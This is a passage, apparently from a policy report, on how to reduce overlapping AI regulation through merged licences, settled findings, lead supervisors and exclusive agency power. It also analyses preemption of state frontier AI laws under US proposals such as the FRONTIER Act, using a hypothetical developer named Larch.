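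The objection about power is harder to answer, because once California designates a federal rule, federal officials can change what a developer using that rule has to do under California law. No state official needs to approve the change as long as the new version still qualifies. California keeps a good deal of control, since it chooses whether to designate a rule and its attorney general can enforce the standard. But state enforcement means that a state court may have to interpret a federal rule. Larch could face a state fine even if the federal agency considered its 60-hour report on time because the clock had started later, should California's attorney general disagree. A clause that let developers rely on the agency's published interpretation would protect Larch, but it would give the federal government still more influence over California's law.

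## One supervisor or one combined licence

Equivalence spares a developer some work but leaves two authorities regulating the same conduct. A government that runs both firm licensing and model approval can go further by reducing the number of permissions or the number of officials who can grant and withdraw them. If Larch needs a firm licence from one agency and an approval for each model from another, the government could simplify this in several ways.

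| Design | What Larch would face | Closest existing case |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the licences | One application covering the company and the model | US biological medicines |
| Make findings final | Two permissions, but officials granting one cannot reopen what the other settled | US nuclear plants |
| Drop a layer | Only a firm licence, or only model approvals | No complete example in frontier AI |
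| Name a lead supervisor | Several agencies, one of which runs the case | EU insurance groups and data protection |
| Give one authority exclusive power | One agency, with the others barred from acting on the same ground | The EU's AI Office |

### Merging the plant licence and the product licence

Until the 1990s, a company needed two licences to sell a vaccine, blood product or other biological medicine in the United States, one for the product and one for the establishment that made it. Manufacturers complained that applying for both added substantially to the cost of each product, according to the FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999).

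The FDA began to merge the two licences in May 1996, starting with four categories that included monoclonal antibodies for use in the body and therapeutic products made with recombinant DNA. The FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) explains that laboratories had become much better at characterising these products, so tests of the finished product revealed more. The agency left out vaccines because healthy people take them, and blood because a test of the finished product might miss an infectious agent.

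Congress wrote the single licence into law in 1997, and from December 1999 the FDA applied it to all biological products, including vaccines and blood. A company now files one application. To approve it, the FDA must still find that the product is safe, pure and potent and that the plant meets standards designed to keep it that way.

The merger therefore removed a form but kept both tests. The rules on good manufacturing practice stayed in force. Applicants no longer had to describe floor plans, ventilation and pest control in the application, and inspectors could check these at the plant before approval. A blood industry group objected to describing its members' organisation and quality assurance in the application, but the FDA kept the requirement because poor management at some firms had led to serious enforcement cases.

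The FDA estimated that paperwork for a new application, which takes around 1,600 hours to prepare, would fall by only about 10%. Later changes became much easier. A blood company that altered how it irradiated four products at three sites used to file 12 supplements, and under the new system it could file one.

Larch would like one licence to cover its four models, which share servers. A change to server security would then need one amendment instead of four. But the FDA put several products on one licence only where they had been on the market for a long time and it knew them well, so new frontier models would not qualify under that test.

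The FDA first dropped the separate plant application for products whose tests had become good. Tests of frontier models can miss a dangerous ability, so they are closer to tests of blood. A combined AI licence should therefore keep a long section on the company.

Two smaller features of the merger would transfer more easily to AI. Before 1996, each contractor carrying out a significant manufacturing step needed its own licence. The FDA then let one applicant take responsibility for every site. An AI developer could similarly take responsibility for a data centre that another company runs. The agency also said that, where a licence covers several products, it could license only the compliant sites, so the applicant need not lose the whole licence over one bad site.

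The change caused little disruption for existing companies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an old pair of licences still in force in December 1999 counted as one approved application. However, some duplication survived for years. A testing rule that duplicated what the licence applications already required stayed in force until the FDA's *Revocation of General Safety Test Regulations* (2015) removed it.

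### Keeping two permissions but settling questions once

A utility in the United States once needed a permit to build a nuclear reactor and later a separate licence to run it, so a dispute about the design could reopen after the utility had spent billions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offered another route in *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989). The NRC can certify a standard reactor design by rule. When a utility then applies for a combined licence to build and operate a plant, the NRC treats the certified design questions as resolved, a principle known as finality.

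Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of standard design certifications*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may alter a certification only through public rulemaking and on listed grounds. For example, it may do so if the design broke the rules in force when the NRC certified it, or if the change is necessary for adequate protection of public health, safety or security. The NRC's newer licensing rules, known as Part 53, repeat these limits. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) also extended certifications from 15 years to 40.

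Finality also binds the builder. The expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, was the first American project to use the combined licence from start to finish. The NRC issued the licences in February 2012. That April, its inspectors found that steel reinforcement for Unit 3's foundation did not match the certified design. The owners had to seek licence amendments, and the builders did not pour the foundation until March 2013.

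The owners needed well over 100 amendments before both reactors were running in 2024. In 2020, for example, they found that two buildings stood slightly too close together in places, and asked the NRC to reduce the required gap from four inches to three. An environmental group sought a hearing and lost, and the NRC approved the change.

The project finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. Most of the overrun had causes other than finality, including faulty prefabricated modules and Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017. The NRC had also made the system more flexible by letting owners change many minor details themselves if the change passed set safety tests, and sometimes keep building at their own risk while it considered an amendment.

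A government could treat its findings about Larch's weight security as settled in every model approval. Suppose each model assessment costs $1 million, and a quarter of that is spent re-examining facts about the company. With six models a year, treating those facts as settled would save $1.5 million. But if every change to them, such as a new data centre or a reorganised security team, required a $50,000 amendment, 30 changes a year would use up the saving. AI companies reorganise far more often than power stations do, so the rule would have to specify from the start which details Larch may change without an amendment.

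The protection should also be much shorter than 40 years. A finding that only 50 named people can access the weights might stand for a year, unless evidence shows it has become false. A finding that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon should not bind anyone once the developer has given the model new tools.

### Regulating only the firm, or only the model

The simplest way to end overlap between firm licences and model approvals is to have only one layer of regulation. The company-based regime that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose comes close to that.

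They point out that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and how much computing power it uses to answer a question. An official who approves the weights alone may miss both. Financial and insurance regulators already supervise companies whose risky products change quickly. Triggers based on training compute can also create inconsistencies. One state might count the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or to repeat a failed run, and another might not. The same model could then fall under one law but not the other, even though both set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

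Under a single government, dropping model approvals would save the most money, cutting Larch's yearly bill in the earlier cost example from $8 million to $2 million. But no official would then judge a particular model before its release, and that check is the hardest to replace. In the earlier example, even a perfect audit let 20% of dangerous faults through.

Keeping only model approvals would save less ($2 million) and would leave training and internal use unsupervised. Legislators could require approval before training starts, but officials would then have to repeat the firm-level security review for every model application.

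Aviation has kept both kinds of approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies, since a factory can build a good design badly. AI has little need for this kind of production licence, because a developer can copy a model's weights perfectly. Licensing AI firms is still worthwhile, mainly to address the risks from theft, insiders and internal use.

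### A lead supervisor

When several authorities have a legitimate interest in one company, they can keep their powers and let one of them lead. European insurance supervisors do this for groups with subsidiaries in several countries. Under the Solvency II directive, which took effect in 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A group may calculate this amount with its own mathematical model if its supervisors approve the model.

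The group supervisor, usually the one in the parent company's home country, has six months to reach a joint decision with the other supervisors. During that time, any of them can refer a disagreement to the EU's insurance authority, and the group supervisor must follow the authority's decision. If none of them does and they still cannot agree, the group supervisor decides alone after considering the others' views.

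A national supervisor that is overruled on a group's model can still make a local subsidiary hold extra capital if the model fits that subsidiary badly. This corrects for local risk without reopening the approval, so the group keeps a single approved model. An AI regulator could similarly accept the lead supervisor's decision on a model but require an extra filter for users in its own country.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has worked less smoothly. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the privacy authority where it has its main European base. For Meta, Google, Apple and many others, that is the Irish authority. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot settle an objection, a board of all the national authorities decides it.

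The Irish authority began investigating WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and sent out a draft decision two years later, with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected. In July 2021 the board told Ireland to add further breaches to its findings and reassess the fine, and the final fine was €225 million.

A dispute over Facebook and Instagram took even longer. The complaints were filed in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect. In its draft decision, the Irish authority accepted Meta's main legal argument for using personal data in advertising. The board rejected that argument, and the Irish authority announced fines of €390 million in January 2023. The board had also told the authority to open a new investigation. The authority sued, arguing that the board could not give such an order, and lost in January 2025.

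These cases support the complaint that a home regulator may be too lenient. They also show that other authorities can correct this, though only after the home regulator produces a draft. The insurance rules set a deadline for the joint decision. The GDPR set a deadline for other authorities to object, but none for the lead authority to finish investigating. In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that will normally require a draft within 15 months, with extensions for complex cases. Fifteen months would still be too slow for AI, since a developer may replace a model within that time.

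The GDPR also has an emergency procedure, which lets an authority that sees an urgent need act in its own country for up to three months. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used this power in July 2023 to restrict Meta's targeted advertising. Norway then went to the board, which in October told Ireland to impose a ban across the whole European Economic Area.

American states could agree on a lead supervisor, so that Larch could send one incident report instead of three. California would be the obvious choice because most of the large developers are based there. New York and Illinois would want a deadline and an emergency power of their own, because they would be relying on a state whose budget depends heavily on taxes from the industry it supervises.

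### Exclusive power in Brussels

Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models, so firms do not need a home regulator for those duties. The Commission acts through the AI Office. Larch cannot get more lenient enforcement by choosing where to put its European headquarters, and 27 national authorities cannot interpret the same duty differently.

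The Commission makes the decision, but national authorities can ask it to use its powers when they need help with their own work, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model.

The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's exclusive role to most systems that a company builds on its own model. The earlier split between supervisors was awkward because a fault in a chatbot may come from the model, the filters or the instructions around it. The exceptions include law enforcement, border control and financial firms, where national authorities already know the users and their other legal duties.

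Supervision also remains split if a Belgian company builds an assistant on Larch 5 that is almost identical to Larch's own. A Belgian authority supervises the assistant, and the AI Office supervises the model. A flaw in the model could then start two investigations, and the Belgian authority would need information from the AI Office or Larch.

The AI Office's exclusive power also covers only the AI Act, so it would not prevent action under the GDPR. Italy's privacy authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, when OpenAI had no European base and therefore no lead authority. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Ireland, so a similar case would normally go through the Irish authority.

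### Exclusive power in Washington

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July House text, would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only federal way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would bind every department and the president. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms this intention.

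Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. Commerce could still use its export powers if it feared that a foreign intelligence service would obtain a model, and the Defense Department could still drop a supplier it distrusted. Officials might cite such a reason to avoid section 8. The bill makes that harder because it covers any action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A court could therefore look beyond the stated reason, but officials' actual motives would still be hard to prove, particularly if the evidence was classified.

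An order would normally go through these steps:

- The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
- The Secretary decides within 30 days of the request.
- The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, with written findings, and renew it on fresh findings.

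A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review the provisional order until there was a final one, except on a constitutional claim. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days and let the order lapse without any judge examining the evidence. The 18-day restriction on Fable 5 would have fitted within that period. A developer would gain a hearing and a written explanation, which Anthropic had no statutory right to under the export directive, but it might lose the chance to go to court in time.

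The rule on technical evidence also has a weakness. Before a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment that applies any relevant methods the Secretary has published. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion could avoid this constraint by publishing none.

Congress has not agreed on which department should have the power. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes a rival bill, also from July, that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make compliance a condition of deployment and have the Energy Department plan a permanent oversight system, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before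 Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An earlier Senate bill (U.S. Congress, 2024) proposed a single AI Safety Review Office to oversee models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

If Congress passed both July bills, they could contradict each other. Under section 8, no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to that section. A Homeland Security order under the kill switch law could therefore be unenforceable, unless a court decided that the later law had overridden the earlier one. Adding one sentence to either bill would resolve the conflict.

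Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow. The update proposes an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and a wider power to block dangerous models. The July clause excludes other agencies only where the risk is both catastrophic and imminent. If the new office could also block a model whose danger was less immediate, other agencies could still act against the same model on the same evidence unless the clause were widened to match.

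### Capture, single failure and lost expertise

When one official decides, an industry has fewer people to influence. The risk of undue influence is greater if that official also has a duty to promote the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974. The Interior Department dismantled its Minerals Management Service after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill because the agency had both collected oil revenue and policed drilling safety. The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict, since it promotes American technology exports.

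Several agencies are not necessarily safer than one, because each may have too few experts to challenge a developer, and outsiders can watch one visible regulator more easily than six obscure ones. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. However, a captured regulator is more likely to do nothing than to issue a bad order, and publishing orders does not reveal inaction. At the very largest developers, licensed verifiers would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but section 8 would not make the Secretary explain a decision to ignore the referral. Requiring the Secretary to answer in writing within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would expose such inaction.

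A single decision-maker can also make an honest mistake. In the earlier calculation, a second independent reviewer cut the share of missed faults from 20% to 4%. Section 8 would keep most of that benefit, as long as the Secretary listens, because the NSA, the Energy Department and others could still examine a model and warn the Secretary. They could not restrict the model themselves on that ground, which avoids the extra false alarms that come from giving several agencies a veto.

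When the Secretary does not listen, Congress could borrow from the GDPR. It could let a second agency suspend a model for 72 hours, without renewal, while the Secretary considers the agency's evidence. A developer would dislike this, but three days offline is a minor loss if the agency is right. Congress could see from the record if the agency used the power carelessly.

The July bill is weakest on expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. This official would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations, and would also license verifiers and review incident reports. The bill authorises no budget for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and does not mention CAISI.

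An earlier version was more generous to CAISI and would have established it by law inside Commerce, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The LessWrong post adds that the draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Under section 8, the final decision also belongs to the Secretary, who is a politician. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

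Congress could create two AI bodies in the same department. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill to put CAISI on a statutory footing, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), a different under secretary, the one responsible for standards, would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation. The U.S. House of Representatives also sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science. If each committee protects the body it creates, two under secretaries could each have their own testers, even though the law was meant to produce one supervisor.

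Any new office would also have to be set up quickly. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system needs a new act of Congress and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Recruiting staff for a new office would add further delay. The FDA avoided this problem when it merged its licences by keeping its central reviewers and field inspectors and having them work on one application. Congress could do the same by moving CAISI's staff into the Office of AI Security on the day it opens. It could also let the office borrow specialists in hacking and nuclear weapons from the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, since they would be hard to hire.

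## Federal preemption of state frontier AI laws

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would determine which federal official can block a dangerous model, but it would not change Larch's duties under California, New York and Illinois law. Congress can end those duties through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A federal statute is a ceiling if it forbids states from adding stricter rules, and a floor if it allows stricter rules.

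### What preemption can reach

After the hypothetical accident on the Belgian grid, Larch had to report to five offices, four of them in American states. If there were a federal incident rule and states could not add their own requirements, Larch would report to one office in Washington and one in Brussels, apart from the urgent warning. It could also face one American fine instead of three for skipping a safety test.

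The other overlaps would remain. Congress cannot repeal the EU's AI Act, so Larch would still have two days to tell the AI Office about the damage to the grid. Commerce and the Defense Department could still give Larch incompatible orders, because both are federal. Larch's framework could still clash with the approval conditions for one of its models. A bill that combined a ceiling with federal firm licences and federal model approvals would remove duplication among the states but create a new overlap at the federal level.

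### What an executive order can do

President Trump tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

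The order could not cancel a state statute by itself. The Constitution ranks treaties and federal statutes above state law, and an agency's regulation has the same force only if Congress gave the agency power to write it. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling and reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, even where state procedural rules would have barred this. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the president's memorandum did not bind Texas.

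The task force therefore has to rely on existing legal grounds. A claim that the frontier laws burden interstate commerce would be hard to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A free-speech claim might do better, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other disputed content. But a report on whether a model can help someone build a weapon is more factual, which would help the state defend its law.

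The Justice Department formed the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado then replaced that law with lighter requirements. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since the legislature had already postponed the law before xAI sued. As of early December, the department does not appear to have challenged any of the three frontier laws.

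### A three-year bar on regulating development

Congress, unlike the president, has the power to preempt state AI laws, but it has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a narrower proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

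The draft would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model meets its safety thresholds. States could still have applied general laws and regulated what happens after deployment. In return, large developers would have had to follow a framework, report incidents and hire federally licensed verifiers.

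*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sorts state laws into those the draft bill would "federalize", such as SB 53, and those it would preempt, such as a California law on summaries of training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the bill does not make this distinction. States could no longer enforce their laws in either group.

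It is hard to say how many other laws the clause would have preempted. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts would consider a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models, even though the law addressed the businesses that offer the chatbots. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly have preempted a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

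Bullock would accept a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress displaces state law only on the subjects it regulates itself. The draft would displace much more state law than that, and Bullock judged that it would do more harm than good as written, even though its federal safety provisions were the best yet proposed.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, came much closer to a one-to-one exchange. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

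- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, what their tests found, and related facts about a model
- audits, evaluations and certifications by outsiders
- reporting safety incidents to a government.

States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. The purchasing exception could matter a good deal, because California could probably require any developer that wanted the state's business to publish a detailed framework.

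Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But section 9 has no end date, whereas the June draft's ban would have expired after three years.

The effect of section 9 depends largely on the word "new", which the bill does not define. It could mean later than the Act, in which case the three existing state laws would remain in force. However, section 9 also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Alternatively, "new" could mean additional to the Act's own duties. California could then keep enforcing every duty that matched a federal one, so section 9 would remove the differences between state and federal law but leave the duplication. All three laws would be preempted in full only if courts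 gave the word almost no weight. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting the word or listing the statutes it intends to preempt.

Section 9 would also displace state rules without always replacing them with federal ones. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, had revenue of $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over the past three years. All three states would treat it as a large developer, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because it requires at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months. If section 9 displaced the state duties, no American law would make this company publish a safety framework. The Under Secretary could widen this gap by raising the federal thresholds, but could not lower them to close it.

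The bill would also leave a gap in time, because preemption under section 9 has no delayed start but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. California's existing duty could therefore lapse up to 12 months before the federal duty began. A sentence postponing preemption until each federal duty takes effect would fix this.

The federal rule would be stricter in one respect than the state rules it displaced. The FRONTIER Act counts any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

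Section 9 might also not preempt the states' strongest tools. A state approval scheme would probably be preempted, because the second area mentions approvals required for release. But a plain ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. If enforced in court, such a ban might survive section 9 unless judges found that it conflicted with the Act in some other way, and a state could then forbid a release but not require an incident report.

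### The turn towards a floor

By September the Senate was discussing a stronger federal law that would also override state ones. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block an unsafe model, and its developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had published no text, so outsiders could not tell which state laws would survive.

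On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to set strong federal minimum standards and let states go further. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The Senate talks stalled later that month.

Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act and an outline of the SAFE AI Act, both House proposals of 19 November, moved in the direction the coalition wanted. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the outline. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

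By 4 December the SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that this draft, the updated FRONTIER Act and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and would require developers to meet federal safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

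| Proposal | What states could not do | What states could still do | When the bar ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate model development | Apply general laws and regulate what happens after deployment | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Apply general laws, regulate users, protect minors, set purchasing terms | Never |
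| Senate talks, September 2026 | Enforce AI laws that the bill overrode | Not settled | Not settled |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | No bar on stronger laws | Keep or adopt stronger laws | Not applicable |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline and December draft | No bar on stronger laws | Keep or adopt stronger laws | Not applicable |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | No bar on stronger laws | Keep or adopt stronger laws | Not applicable |

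A bill can preserve stronger state laws and still preempt those that repeat federal duties, so the later proposals do not rule out some preemption.

None of these bills is close to passing. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill still pending then will have to start again under Democratic majorities. Obernolte, the original FRONTIER Act's lead Republican, has not joined the updated version. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House wants Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". Trump might therefore veto a federal minimum standard that lets states go further. Industry also wants a single rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the trade group's campaign as part of a fight that technology companies had already lost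 in the Senate and in Connecticut.

### The case for a ceiling

Supporters of a ceiling make roughly this argument:

- Every extra state law makes developers pay again for protection they already provide.
- AI development crosses state lines, so one state's rule affects people who never voted for it.
- The federal government has more expertise than any state.
- Congress should therefore set one rule and forbid states to add to it.

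The cost is probably small under the present laws. In the earlier example, a full set of assessments cost a developer $8 million a year, and the developer could reuse some of its evidence in each additional regime.

| Design | Regimes that need separate work | Yearly cost if 90% of evidence is reusable | Yearly cost if 50% is reusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three state laws and the EU | 4 | $10.4 million | $20 million |
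| Federal ceiling and the EU | 2 | $8.8 million | $12 million |
| Federal floor, three state laws and the EU | 5 | $11.2 million | $24 million |
| Federal floor that all three states accept as equivalent, and the EU | 2 | $8.8 million plus any stricter state duties | $12 million plus any stricter state duties |

The 90% figure is probably more accurate, because the three state texts share most of their wording. If it is right, a ceiling would save Larch $2.4 million a year compared with a plain floor, or 0.06% of its $4 billion revenue. The saving would be larger if future state laws had less in common.

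Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks do not stop at state borders. This supports a federal law more clearly than a federal ceiling on state rules. If risks cross borders, a lax state endangers its neighbours, and a federal floor would prevent that. A strict state causes trouble for its neighbours only when its rule changes the product they receive. A state rule on how to train a model could do this, but the three existing state laws mostly require documents, reports and audits, which do not change the model.

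Bullock makes the best case for federal expertise. Illinois's Act gives the state no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be undemanding. California can do little about a thin safety framework, and Bullock reports that xAI complies with SB 53 by describing its safety practices only in brief, general terms. Commerce could set minimum standards for frameworks and license the auditors, but it would have the same powers under a federal floor that left stricter state laws in place. Bullock wants a strong federal regime but argues that Congress should preempt state law narrowly, one issue at a time.

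The argument for a ceiling also depends on the premise that the extra protection from stricter state rules is worth less than it costs. This is plausible for a third version of the same incident form, but much less so for the Illinois audit.

### The case for a floor

Supporters of a floor point out that states have served as a testing ground. New York and Illinois each added to California's template, and according to Bullock, the June draft then copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. A ceiling imposed in 2025 would have left Congress with little to copy. But experiments with frontier AI rules are hard to confine to one state, and comparing three nearly identical laws shows little about which rules work best.

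States can also act when federal officials do not. Bullock wrote in July that Lutnick, whose department would run the new regime, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Trahan's office answered this worry about the June draft by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard, so that the federal government would not be a "single point of failure". The July bill did the same. This has a considerable advantage over ordinary preemption because it would keep a second enforcer without keeping a second set of rules.

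Its protection has limits. For the duties that apply only to the very largest developers, a state attorney general could not sue over violations that the federal attorney general was already pursuing, and the court would pause any state case that had begun earlier. This would spare Larch two fines for the same conduct, but it would also let an administration friendly to a company protect it by suing first and settling cheaply. State enforcers also could not restore a duty that Commerce had weakened.

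Delay may be the strongest reason for a federal floor. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long given the speed of AI progress. State laws would stay in force during that time. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be harder to deny.

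Congress could limit this problem by ending preemption after a few years, as the June draft would have done. But that draft would also have ended the powers of the federal regulator, CAISI, three years after enactment. If Congress failed to act, states would regain their authority just as CAISI lost its powers.

### A national standard by copying

States might arrive at a single standard without Congress by copying one another's laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state template as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". The content of the rules is already largely the same in the states that have them, and developers with users across the country have little reason to write a weaker framework for the other 47 states.

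Copying works less well for paperwork and enforcement. Each state that joins adds another recipient for incident reports and another possible fine. If each further state added only 1% to the $8 million for new work, three states would cost Larch $8.16 million and fifty would cost $11.92 million. Each new legislature may also want to improve on the template, and no national body can stop one state from changing a definition that the others share. If a dozen more states joined, a common filing office would be more valuable than another round of identical statutes.

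### What a floor leaves in place

A federal floor alone would add a federal regime to the state ones without reducing duplication. If Congress passed a floor that required incident reports within 15 days, Larch would have to file with the federal government as well as with each of the three states.

The state clauses on deemed compliance could remove much of this work. A public federal statute with its own incident rules would be a far better candidate for designation than the secret voluntary framework of 2026, but California and New York could still decline to designate it. A federal law under which government staff tested models directly might also fail the Illinois condition on independent audits, even though it would be stricter overall. Illinois could amend its clause to accept an equally rigorous government examination.

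Congress could also write the equivalence into the federal law, so that it would not depend on three state offices. A developer that met a federal duty would then also meet any state duty that required no more. In the example, Larch could use one form everywhere, but New York and Illinois would keep their 72-hour deadline and every state would get a copy. Illinois would also keep its audit until the federal audit covered the same matters. Commerce could publish a comparison of the state and federal duties. A state could challenge the comparison in court, and the state's version would apply until the court ruled.

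Such a clause would help only developers that complied. If Larch missed the federal deadline, it would lose its protection under state law, and four governments could each fine it for the same late report unless Congress also required them to deduct fines already paid.
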